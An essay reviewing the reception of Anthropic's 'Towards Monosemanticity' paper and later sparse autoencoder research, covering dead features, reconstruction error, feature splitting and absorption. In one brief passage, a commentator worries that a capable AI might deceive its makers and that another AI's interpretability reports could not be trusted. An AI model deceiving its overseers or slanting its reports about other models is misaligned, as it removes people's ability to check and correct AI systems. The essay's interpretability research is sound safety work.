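# How "Towards Monosemanticity" was received and what held up

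## What the paper showed and how it was first received

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained neural network by identifying its components and working out what each one contributes. In October 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, proposed a new kind of component for language models. The team trained a small auxiliary network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the internal activity of a very simple language model. This produced several thousand units, most of which a person could label, for example as Arabic script, DNA sequences, or the word "the" in mathematical prose. The paper prompted extensive research by other groups and, later, considerable criticism.

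### Neurons and superposition

A language model takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a score, called a logit, to each possible next token. Neurons do part of the computation in between. Each neuron outputs a number, called its activation, and the activations of all the neurons in a layer form a vector. The obvious way to interpret the model is to pick a neuron, collect the texts that activate it, and look for what they have in common.

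A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. In the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron like this polysemantic, and they call a unit that responds to only one thing monosemantic. Someone who sees a polysemantic neuron fire cannot tell what it is responding to, and so cannot reason about the network one neuron at a time.

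Anthropic had offered an explanation in 2022, in *Toy Models of Superposition*. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, meaning a pattern of activation across many neurons. Scott Alexander's lay guide to *Towards Monosemanticity*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten as *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, illustrates the idea with two neurons and five concepts. "Dog" is the pair of activations (0.5, 0), "apple" is (1, 0.5), and the other three concepts complete a pentagon. The pair identifies a concept as long as only one is present at a time. If "dog" and "heart" occur together, their vectors add up and the sum may look like "apple". The scheme is therefore useful only when concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time. Most concepts are sparse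 (very little text is about DNA, for example), and a layer with hundreds of neurons has room for a great many directions that barely interfere with one another.

Anthropic tried training models without superposition, including some in which only one neuron was active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues explain this with a toy case. Take a single on/off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and must guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss, even though the example involves no superposition. The team concluded that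 changing the design of language models would not make their neurons readable, and turned to decomposing an ordinary model after training.

### How the sparse autoencoder works

The decomposition writes the layer's activation vector x, for a given token, as a weighted sum of directions:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a vector of length one, the direction of feature i. The number fᵢ(x) is the feature's activation, and b is a constant offset. The full set of features is the dictionary. When a dictionary has more directions than the layer has neurons, there are endlessly many ways to write x as such a sum, and what narrows them down is the demand that only a few of the fᵢ(x) differ from zero. Finding the best sparse sum exactly is NP-hard, which in practice means hopeless at this scale. The autoencoder settles for an approximation that it can compute in one step:

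f(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

Here W is a matrix of learned weights, c is a vector of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. This half of the network is the encoder. The other half, the decoder, plugs the results into the weighted sum and so produces a reconstruction, x̂. Training adjusts all the weights and offsets to minimise the following quantity, averaged over the samples:

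‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with total feature activation, so a feature stays at zero unless activating it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the penalty. The constant λ sets the penalty's weight. Without the penalty, an autoencoder wider than its input could just learn to copy that input. Neither term measures whether the features are meaningful or what the language model goes on to predict. The experimenters hope that sparse features will be readable, and they have to check this after training.

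Bricken and colleagues tried several stronger algorithms for this problem but preferred the autoencoder, partly because it can handle billions of samples. They also reasoned that a more powerful algorithm might recover information from the activations that the language model itself cannot access. An autoencoder is built much like one of the model's own layers, so it should have similar abilities.

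The language model was about as simple as a transformer (the standard design) can be while still having neurons. It had one attention block, which moves information between tokens, and one MLP layer, which held its 512 neurons. The team trained it on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text, then trained autoencoders on 8 billion of its activation vectors. The autoencoders ranged in size from 512 features, one per neuron, to 131,072. Most of the analysis concerns a run called A/1, which had 4,096 features. Using a single layer made the features easier to study, because a feature's effect on the logits is very nearly linear and a few matrix multiplications show which tokens it promotes.

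### The evidence that features beat neurons

"Towards Monosemanticity" uses a feature for Arabic script as its main example. To test the feature, the team scored each token by how much more likely it is in Arabic script than in text generally, and compared the scores with the feature's activations. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% at high activations. The feature also misses some Arabic, including several cases of the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature fires instead. No single neuron picks out Arabic script in the same way, and the neuron whose activity tracks the feature most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part.

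A second set of tests measured how the feature affects the model's output. These are better evidence than the tests of what activates it, because the autoencoder isn't trained on the model's output. When the team removed the feature by subtracting its contribution from the activation vector, the model got worse at predicting Arabic tokens and slightly better at predicting punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts. Given the numbers from 1 to 10, the model would normally keep counting, but it produced Arabic text when the team held the feature at its highest observed value.

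Features for DNA, Hebrew and base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits) passed similar tests, though less evenly. The DNA feature's correlation with its score was 0.8, but the base64 feature's was only 0.38, which the team attributed to the base64 score also counting other kinds of code. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the four features they tested this way because they are easy to check. There is no similarly simple way to check a feature for text about fantasy games.

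"Towards Monosemanticity" relied on human judgement to assess the typical feature. Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. A neuron with several meanings often seems to have only one if you read only the texts that activate it most, so the team divided each unit's activation range into equal intervals and Jermyn scored each interval against a single overall hypothesis. The 14-point rubric covered confidence, specificity, and how well the hypothesis fitted both the texts and the promoted tokens. Jermyn scored 412 intervals across 162 features and neurons. Astral Codex Ten mistook 412 for the number of units. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis at all.

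Scores from one rater with a stake in the result are weak evidence, and blinding may have done little if the rater knew how each kind of unit tends to behave. Still, generous scoring can't easily explain a gap of 12 to 0, and two automated tests also favored features over neurons. In both, Anthropic's model Claude wrote a description of each unit from examples. In the first test, Claude used the description to predict the unit's activations on new text, and did significantly better for features than for neurons. In the second, it used the description to predict whether the unit would promote a given token, with some tokens that the unit does promote and others chosen at random. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

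The automated result was much less favorable than the human one. Neurons did slightly better than chance and features did clearly better than neurons, but a description that gets a quarter of such easy questions wrong does not fully explain a feature. The LessWrong moderator who picked out the paper for the forum's readers raised a similar concern in 2023, agreeing that features were more interpretable than neurons but doubting how useful the interpretations were in absolute terms.

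### First reactions

Announcing *Towards Monosemanticity* on LessWrong, Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2023) wrote that the Anthropic team felt, for the first time, that the main obstacle to understanding large models was "engineering rather than science". According to the paper, superposition had been the scientific obstacle, and the method seemed to undo it. The remaining problem was size, which is the kind of problem large AI companies know how to solve. A layer 10,000 neurons wide with a dictionary 100 times wider would need an autoencoder of about 20 billion parameters, and training it might cost more than training the model under study.

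But "Towards Monosemanticity" also lists difficulties that more computing power would not obviously remove. The team looked for a way to measure whether an autoencoder was working and found none that satisfied them. They wrote that they were to some extent "wandering in the dark" about what counts as a good feature, which is a scientific problem that the slogan left out.

The first response outside Anthropic was an attempt to replicate the result. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who had seen early results from the team, trained an autoencoder on a different one-layer model and reported, in a comment published with the paper, that "the core results of this paper seem to replicate". More than half of his features almost never fired, and he could not make sense of them. Of the first eight he looked at among the remaining features, six seemed interpretable, though eight is a tiny sample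 and he did not claim to have studied the question rigorously. He also found that about 92% of the remaining features were spread across many neurons, which supports the claim that studying neurons one at a time would have missed them. He released two trained autoencoders, his rough training code and a tutorial, which were probably more important for what followed.

Nanda's model also had only one layer, and a reader on LessWrong explained why that might matter. In a one-layer model the neurons feed almost directly into the logits, so an autoencoder trained on them is in effect sorting the model's outputs. A feature for "the" in materials science, for example, is strange as a category of input but makes sense as a way of raising the odds of "magnetic", "coupling" and "scattering" together. In a deep network most layers affect the output through other layers, so the close match between what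 triggers a feature and what it promotes may not hold. Bricken and colleagues had similarly conceded that the linearity that made their model convenient could also make the results less likely to carry over to other models.

They answered by pointing to work that another team had done at the same time on deeper models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues trained autoencoders on two open models, Pythia-70M, which has six layers, and Pythia-410M, which has 24. They used the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to, whereas Anthropic had used the neurons. One of Cunningham's co-authors compared the two projects in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*. Excluding the parameters that translate between tokens and vectors, the Pythia models have about 19 million and 300 million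 parameters, compared with roughly 200,000 in Anthropic's model. But Anthropic trained its autoencoders on 8 billion tokens, while Cunningham's team used 10 million. Cunningham's team found features of the same general kind, such as one for apostrophes. Switching that feature off made the model less likely to predict an "s" next.

The co-author called the coincidence a form of replication, which is fair for the findings, but both teams were following an interim report by Lee Sharkey and colleagues, who had already used a sparse autoencoder to get a large dictionary out of a one-layer transformer. Bricken and colleagues credit Sharkey's group with concentrating on this approach, which was one of several that Anthropic had been investigating. Sharkey was also a co-author of the Cunningham paper. Some years earlier, other researchers had applied sparse autoencoders to word embeddings, the vectors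 that represent words.

Lay commentary was enthusiastic. In November 2023, Alexander joked that Anthropic claimed to have "gazed inside an AI and seen its soul". His favourite example was a feature for God, which raises the probability of "bless", "forbid", "damn" and "-zilla", though the neuron that contributes most to it seems to respond mainly to non-English text. He was more cautious about the next step, because nobody could read millions of features by hand and another AI would have to do it. If the worry is that a capable AI might deceive its makers, its reports on a similar AI offer little reassurance. On LessWrong, one sceptic granted that the progress was real but called the method weak, in the sense that confidence in it rests on its having worked so far, with no theoretical guarantee that it will keep working for a different or more powerful system.

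### Who took it up

Sceptics and enthusiasts could now try the method themselves, and it was getting cheaper. In early 2024 a participant in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, published *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. It provided twelve autoencoders, each with about 25,000 features, for a small OpenAI model that interpretability researchers already knew well. A training run had previously taken 20 hours and perhaps $10 of rented computing, but a smaller run now took three hours, partly because of training advice Anthropic had made public. Anyone could download the autoencoders or browse their features on a website called Neuronpedia.

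The large laboratories were also working to improve and scale SAEs. Anthropic's interpretability team reported in its Transformer Circuits Thread that a new way of training them was a significant improvement on the method in the 2023 paper. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in the spring of 2024 that its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to study their basic science. That summer it released Gemma Scope, a collection of hundreds of autoencoders for the company's open Gemma 2 models, which spared outside researchers the most expensive part of the work. In June 2024, OpenAI published *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, along with code and a set of autoencoders for GPT-2 Small. The paper replaced the L1 penalty with a simpler rule that keeps only the k strongest features on each token and sets the rest to zero.

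By the end of 2024, SAEs had become "a big focus of recent mechanistic interpretability work", as Nanda (2024) put it in *Sparse Autoencoders* when introducing a talk assessing the evidence for them. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the literature on the method in March 2025. *Sparse Coding*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 people were working on the subject full time. The figure is rough, and many contributors were probably students who spent a few months on the subject, but it is still large for a line of work that only a handful of people were pursuing in early 2023. The entry lists more than forty papers and posts, and by then the work had spread beyond text to image generators and to models that combine vision with language.

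Accounts differ on how much of this was due to the paper. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, a later essay, gives much of the credit to Nanda's charisma and to the number of young researchers he was mentoring. The GPT-2 Small project is consistent with that explanation, since he was one of its two mentors. An interpretability researcher who reviewed the paper for LessWrong's retrospective on 2023 gave it more credit. The reviewer called SAEs "one of the most important developments in mechanistic interpretability" of the past year or so and thought this was "in substantial part due to Towards Monosemanticity", which had supplied early evidence that the technique worked, useful concepts, and practical advice on training. Both explanations can be true, since Nanda's first public experiments with SAEs were a replication of the paper. The reviewer also had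 "various complaints and caveats", and described SAEs as highly imperfect but the best bet then available. The forum's voters were less enthusiastic. In *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, the paper's announcement ranked 73rd of 662 nominated posts, outside the fifty that the site displays.

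## From one layer to large models: dead features and reconstruction error

Features in the one-layer model affect the logits almost linearly. This made the model convenient to study, but it was also the best reason to doubt that the results would hold elsewhere. As Bricken and colleagues noted, this near-linearity makes linear features more likely to appear, so finding them in a one-layer model is weak evidence about deeper models.

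The same property limits what a single feature can express. Suppose a feature with activation a adds a·l₁ to the logit of one token and a·l₂ to the logit of another. Probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits, so the second token's probability divided by the first's is a constant times exp(a(l₂ − l₁)). As a grows, that ratio can only rise or only fall. With a real concept, such as the temperature in a weather report, the ratio might do both. As the temperature goes up, "pleasant" might first become more likely relative to "extreme" and then less likely. A one-layer model can only produce this pattern by combining several features, and each of them might look meaningless on its own even if the autoencoder had recovered it perfectly. A deeper model has more ways to turn one feature into a complicated output, which could make features easier to read, but it can also spread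 the combination over several layers, which could make them harder to read.

In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reported applying the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The team trained three autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. Many of these features were more abstract than anything in the one-layer model. One fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Russian, Greek, Vietnamese and other languages, and on pictures of the bridge, although the team trained the autoencoder only on text. When they held this feature at ten times its highest observed value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

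Another feature responds to errors in code. It fires on a misspelled variable name in Python and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not on typos in English prose. It also fires on division by zero, so it detects more than misspellings. Forcing the feature to a high value made Claude invent an error message for code that had no bug. Forcing it to a strongly negative value made Claude predict what some faulty code would have printed without the bug.

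Templeton and colleagues chose these examples partly because they were easy to interpret, so they show what the method can find but may not be typical. The team also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, using a larger Claude model to write and test the descriptions, and features again did significantly better. This answers the narrow form of the one-layer objection but leaves two gaps. First, holding a feature at ten times its maximum shows how the direction can affect the model, but its effect at ordinary strengths may differ. Second, the team could check that a concept was present when a feature fired, but had more trouble checking that the feature fired whenever the concept was present.

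Models with several layers also have a problem that a one-layer model cannot have. Training adjusts all the layers together, and it often doesn't matter which layer does a given job, so a single feature may be spread across several. Templeton and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition. An autoencoder trained on one layer's neurons would pick up only a fragment of such a feature. Using the residual stream helps, because the fragments from earlier layers add up there, but those from later layers are still missing. The team called the problem "very fundamental" and did not know how to solve it.

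### Features that never fire

Larger dictionaries also wasted more of their capacity. Of the 4,096 features in the main 2023 run, 168 were dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of 100 million examples. Another 292 were ultralow density features, which fired on fewer than one example in a million and almost never made sense. Bricken and colleagues left both groups out of their interpretability tests, so the favorable scores apply to the remaining 89% of the dictionary.

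In Nanda's replication, the ultralow-density group made up about 60% of the features. His cutoff was one token in 10,000, a hundred times looser, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. He also found that the encoder weights, which determine when a feature fires, pointed in nearly the same direction for the whole group, though the decoder directions had nothing in common. On one input, 95% of the group fired at once. A second autoencoder with a different random starting point produced the same shared encoder direction, which suggested to Nanda that it reflected something real about the language model. He couldn't work out what it meant. When he trained an autoencoder constrained not to use that direction, a new cluster formed around another direction.

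Anthropic offered a more mundane explanation in its February 2024 *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes. Some features never learn a useful decoder direction. Whenever such a feature fires, training pushes it to fire less, and its weights on most neurons shrink towards zero. The exceptions are its weights on a few neurons that are weakly active on all text. After the autoencoder subtracts a fixed offset from its input, these neurons give the encoder a nearly constant value, and a weight of the right sign on that value can turn the feature off. Every failing feature is turned off through the same neurons. This explains the agreement between Nanda's two runs, because these neurons belong to the language model and do not change with the autoencoder's starting point. On this account, the mysterious direction has no meaning and is a side effect of the L1 penalty killing features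 before they become useful.

The waste grew with size. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it stayed silent over 10 million tokens, a shorter test than the one in 2023. By that standard, the dead share rose from 2% in the smallest dictionary to 65% in the largest. Multiplying out gives the following numbers:

| Dictionary size | Share dead | Dead features | Live features |
|---|---|---|---|
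| 1.05 million | 2% | 0.02 million | 1.0 million |
| 4.19 million | 35% | 1.5 million | 2.7 million |
| 33.55 million | 65% | 21.8 million | 11.7 million |

The last step made the dictionary eight times larger but gave it only a little over four times as many live features. Coverage still improved. When Templeton and colleagues looked for features matching particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, the larger dictionaries had features for rarer ones. The number of live features, not the dictionary's total size, predicted whether a concept had its own feature. Dead features therefore used computing power without making the live ones any worse.

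A dead feature can't easily recover, because a unit whose output is always zero receives no training signal of its own. Bricken and colleagues dealt with this by resampling. At four points in training, they found the features that had not fired for 12,500 steps and reset each one to point toward an input the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. This produced more interpretable features but also caused sudden jumps in the loss, and doing it too often made training fail.

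Anthropic's next remedy, "ghost gradients", gave dead features an artificial training signal. In the same February 2024 notes, Anthropic reported that a bug had applied ghost gradients to every feature at the start of training, and that fixing the bug made the results worse. The technique helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference in early experiments on larger ones. The team said it did not really understand when or why ghost gradients helped, and it revised its view again a month later.

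In OpenAI's version, described in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the main autoencoder first reconstructs the activations, leaving an error e = x − x̂. Up to 512 features that haven't fired for about 10 million tokens are then used to reconstruct e, and their squared error, multiplied by 1/32, is added to the main loss. This trains dead features on what the live features missed and takes about 10% more computing. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) describes an auxiliary loss with the same settings, under the name "Ghost Grad", and reports that adding it largely stopped the number of dead features from growing during training. Anthropic later adopted a small penalty on features that don't fire, which its *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes as "extremely helpful in reducing dead features".

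All these remedies treat feature death as something that goes wrong during training. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, showed that many features are dead before training begins. They started from a puzzle: the same autoencoder setup gave almost no dead features on GPT-2 and 72% on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins. The difference lies in the average activation, μ. A feature with encoder weights w receives the input

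w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The first term is the same for every input, and only the second depends on the content. Suppose one dimension of x is always near 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A feature with a weight of +0.01 on that dimension gets a constant boost of 10 and fires on everything. A feature with a weight of −0.01 gets a constant −10 and never fires. Initial weights are random, so up to half the features can start dead this way. If the autoencoder also keeps only the k strongest features, it keeps the few that line up best with μ every time and excludes nearly all the others.

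Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem by dividing the size of μ by the typical variation around it. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, this ratio had a rank correlation of 0.82 to 0.89 with the share of features that were dead at the start, depending on how they died. The explanation also implies a simple fix, which is to center the activations by subtracting μ first. On AlphaFold3, this cut the share of features dead at the start from 98% to under 5%, whereas OpenAI's auxiliary loss still left at least 75% dead in the worst cases. Centering worked on the middle layer of every model tested except Evo1, a DNA model whose activations vary in only a few directions, and rescaling the activations as well fixed the problem there. The surviving features were also better. On the protein model ESM3, a centered dictionary of 2,048 features captured 100 known biological concepts,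 while an uncentered one of 8,192 captured 73.

Simon and colleagues could train an autoencoder with no dead features for every language model they tried. Their dictionaries were far smaller than Anthropic's largest, so this doesn't prove that tens of millions of features would all survive. Bricken and colleagues had in effect centered their activations in 2023, while Templeton and colleagues' encoder has no such step. That difference might explain the 65% rate of dead features for Claude 3 Sonnet, but outsiders can't check because Claude's activations aren't public. Still, by 2026 researchers could predict feature death from a sample of activations and usually prevent it.

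### What the reconstruction leaves out

An autoencoder with no dead features can still give an incomplete picture of the model. To measure how much is missing, Bricken and colleagues ran the language model in three ways: intact, with the layer's activations replaced by the autoencoder's reconstruction, and with the activations set to zero. If the prediction losses are L, L_SAE and L_zero, then

loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L) / (L_zero − L)

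Substituting the reconstruction from the main dictionary, which had 4,096 features, recovered 79% of the performance lost by deleting the layer. The largest dictionary, with 131,072 features, recovered 94.5%.

Bricken and colleagues advised readers to take these numbers with "a significant grain of salt". They expected a long tail of rare features, so each further percentage point would need more features than the one before. The measure also counts everything the features reconstruct, whether or not anyone understands it. A feature that looks clear at high activations may respond to unrelated things at low ones, but its whole contribution counts as recovered. A stricter test would replace each activation with the value predicted from the feature's written description. The team estimated that doing this naively for 100,000 features would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for a single 4,096-token passage.

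*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, describes another problem with using zero as a baseline. Deleting one MLP layer usually does little harm because the rest of the network still works without it, but deleting the residual stream destroys everything computed so far. The paper reports that at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, an open Google model, zeroing the MLP output raises the loss from 2.54 to 2.69, while zeroing the residual stream raises it to 19.59. An autoencoder that recovers 99% of the loss on the residual stream therefore adds about 0.17, more than deleting the entire MLP layer does, so a high percentage can hide a serious loss of ability.

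Part of the error comes from the L1 penalty, which grows with every unit of activation, so the autoencoder can lower its total loss by making activations slightly too small. For a single feature whose correct value is a, training minimizes (a − f)² + λf, and the minimum is at f = a − λ/2. This systematic underestimate is called shrinkage. Anthropic tried replacing the L1 penalty with one that levels off for strong activations, so that shrinking them would barely reduce the loss. Reconstruction improved, often by a wide margin, but the features became much harder to interpret, and some of them fired on more than 10% of tokens. Anthropic set the idea aside in early 2024. By January 2025 it was again using a penalty of the same shape, combined with a threshold that each feature must pass to count as active.

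Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind took a different approach. A standard encoder determines both which features are present and how strong they are, but only the first job needs a sparsity penalty. Their Gated SAE uses a separate path for each job and applies the sparsity penalty only to the path that switches features on or off. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, this removed the shrinkage, and at typical settings it gave similar reconstructions with half as many active features. Surprisingly, shrinkage was only a small part of the problem. When the team corrected only the feature strengths in an ordinary autoencoder, most of the gap between it and the Gated SAE remained, because the penalty had also distorted the directions that the autoencoder learned.

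Rajamanoharan and colleagues checked whether better reconstruction had made the features harder to interpret. In a blinded comparison of 342 features, raters found the new ones about as interpretable as the old. The new features scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI's method keeps only the k strongest features, so it doesn't need the L1 penalty and avoids the shrinkage it causes.

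Much reconstruction error remained. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* reported that passing GPT-4's activations through its autoencoder made the model perform like one trained with roughly a tenth of the computing power. Someone studying the reconstruction would therefore be studying a noticeably weaker model than GPT-4. This measure is more informative than loss recovered because it compares the damage with something people care about. It also sounds worse, which is reasonable because large language models improve slowly as computing power increases. A small rise in loss can therefore wipe out much of the improvement from the last tenfold increase, including whatever abilities came with it.

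Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but perhaps not to zero. The curve that OpenAI's researchers fitted to their GPT-4 results levels off at a normalized error of 0.09, however much compute is used. A fitted curve is weak evidence about sizes nobody has tried, but other work also suggests that some error would remain. In 2024, *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, by Joshua Engels and colleagues, found that a linear function of the original activations could predict about half of the error, and that large autoencoders mostly did badly on the same passages as small ones. The other half of the error seemed to contain fewer features that the autoencoders had not yet learned. If so, adding features may do little to remove some of the error.

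### Features too rare to find

Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, used the phrase "dark matter" differently in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for July 2024, to describe features so rare that no practical autoencoder would find them. The largest Claude dictionary had features for some of San Francisco's neighborhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Each neighborhood presumably has at least a hundred such places. If each place has its own feature, the model has at least a hundred times more features than the autoencoder found, and the missing ones are correspondingly rare in the training text. Olah thought these rare features might be the vast majority, though individually less important, and that those below some level of rarity might be "effectively impossible" to resolve without a breakthrough.

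Templeton and colleagues had already seen a milder case. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the 34-million-feature dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Their data also gave a rough rule for how large a dictionary must be to include rarer concepts. A dictionary with N live features becomes more likely than not to contain a concept when the concept's frequency reaches about one in N tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would thus need about a billion live features, nearly a hundred times as many as the largest dictionary had. OpenAI similarly suggested that fully mapping a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features.

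This argument's weak point is its assumption that each concept a model represents has its own feature. Templeton and colleagues note that a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and a feature for places in New York State would together pick out New York City. If Claude stores information about coffee shops in such combinations, there may be far fewer missing features than Olah's estimate implies, and a dictionary without a coffee-shop feature could still reconstruct that information. But someone reading the features one at a time would miss the information.

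The amount of computing power required is a harder problem to dismiss. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of a full set of features, even for the one layer they studied. Finding all the features in every layer with their method would take much more computing power than training Claude did. Centering and gating make better use of a dictionary of a given size, but neither reduces the computation nearly enough. Olah saw finding a method that is orders of magnitude more efficient as the critical open question, and it remains open in 2026.

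## Whether the features are the model's own units

*Towards Monosemanticity* took "an agnostic position" on whether features are what a language model is really composed of or just a convenient description after the fact. Bricken and colleagues added only that some of their results suggested features exist beyond individual models. Other researchers hoped for more. Anyone who wants to list everything a model represents, and then check the list for dangers, needs one correct list to exist.

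### Features that recur across models

The evidence came from a second one-layer transformer, which the team trained on the same data from different random starting weights. A feature that was just a quirk of one training run would be unlikely to appear in the other. The team trained an autoencoder on each model and matched every feature from the first autoencoder with the feature from the second whose activations correlated with it most closely over about 41 million tokens. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way. The features for Arabic, Hebrew and DNA scored above 0.9.

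Two features can fire on the same tokens and still affect the output differently. The two Arabic features had a correlation of 0.91 in their activations but only 0.23 in the logits they promote. For a pair that fires on an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE*, the activation correlation was 0.98 and the logit correlation was negative. Bricken and colleagues attributed the difference to superposition. They argued that only a few of a feature's effects on the logits matter, such as raising the odds of the period that follows the *PLOS ONE* abbreviation, and that the rest are noise. When they counted only the effect on the token that actually came next, the two measures largely agreed.

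A more serious worry is that both models learned from the same text, so features might recur because of the text alone. As a control, the team shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in the trained model, which kept the numbers but destroyed the learned structure, and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. Many of its features fired on a single token, such as "span" or "nature". Others fired on bits of LaTeX or code with no pattern the team could make out. The team concluded that training gives a model's activations more structure than the text alone would. They also pointed to the intervention tests, such as forcing the Arabic feature on, whose results depend on the model and not just on the text.

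These arguments are good evidence that features track something real, but weaker evidence that features are the model's own units, because a mixture of two real units could also recur across models and have sensible effects.

### Splitting, composition and absorption

The number of features that respond to base64 depends on the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found one with a dictionary of 512 features, three with 4,096, and many more with 16,384. They call this feature splitting. Of the three, one responds more to letters and another to digits. The difference matters for prediction because the tokenizer usually merges consecutive digits into a single token, so the token after a lone digit is probably not a digit. The third feature puzzled the team until they noticed that it responds to base64 that decodes to ordinary text, a distinction nobody had thought to look for.

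Bricken and colleagues saw feature splitting as a matter of resolution. They conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an "idealized set of features", and that a smaller one summarizes that set by using one feature for each cluster of similar true features. If so, choosing the right dictionary size is not very important. But they also noticed that features sometimes merged as the dictionary grew, so the pattern was more complicated than a tree.

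Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, drew the opposite conclusion. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete, and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). To test completeness, they added features from larger dictionaries for GPT-2 Small to smaller ones. A feature that improves the reconstruction carries information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that worsens it duplicates information already there. Of the 1,536 features in their second-smallest dictionary, 657, including one that fires on the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart among the 768 features in the smallest.

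Bricken and colleagues would expect a bigger dictionary to find new features. Merged features are a harder problem for their view, because the training objective encourages merging. Suppose a model represents color and shape separately, as perpendicular directions c and s of length one, and a blue square produces the activation c + s. A "blue" feature and a "square" feature reconstruct this perfectly, with an L1 penalty of 2λ. A single "blue square" feature pointing along (c + s)/√2 also reconstructs it perfectly, with an activation of √2 and a penalty of about 1.41λ. With three colors and three shapes, a large enough dictionary will therefore tend to learn nine combinations instead of the six features the model uses. A dictionary with one feature for every activation vector would have the lowest penalty and explain nothing, so the idealized set of features can't simply be whatever an unlimited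 dictionary learns.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary. This autoencoder represented each direction as a combination of about four of its 2,304 units. The feature for Albert Einstein combined units for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. GPT-4o-mini picked the matching feature out of five 73% of the time when given descriptions of the units.

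This shows that large dictionaries contain a lot of internal structure, but I don't think it proves the Einstein feature is a compound. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and whatever is specific to Einstein may be in the other 45%. Related features also tend to point in similar directions because they lead to similar predictions, so a feature can lie near "scientist" without being built from it. Leask and colleagues studied only two models and no very large dictionaries, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

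The same incentive causes a fault that matters more in practice. Suppose one feature fires on words starting with L and another on "lion". Because "lion" starts with L, the autoencoder can use one fewer active feature by building the L information into the lion feature and leaving the general one off. David Chanin and colleagues named this feature absorption. Someone who checked the L feature's activations would find only L-words and conclude that it works, without seeing the L-words it misses. The gaps in the 2023 Arabic feature, where another feature took over the prefix "al-", look similar.

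Matryoshka SAEs are a partial fix. They nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and train each one to reconstruct the activations using only its own features. The smallest dictionary may have no lion feature, so the general feature has to cover lions. This protects broad features, but the resulting hierarchy still partly reflects the dictionary sizes the experimenter chose.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

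If a model has one correct set of features, two autoencoders trained on it should find much the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features of two dictionaries one to one to maximize their overall similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and by decoder weights gave the same partner, both with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). By this measure, 42% of 32,768 features were shared for Pythia-160M, and 30% of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. Across nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of features still appeared in only one.

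These figures do not directly contradict the 0.72 from 2023. Bricken and colleagues compared activations, not weights, and allowed several features to have the same partner. They also used the older ReLU design with an L1 penalty, and Paulo and Belrose found that this design gives more overlap than the newer TopK design that OpenAI used.

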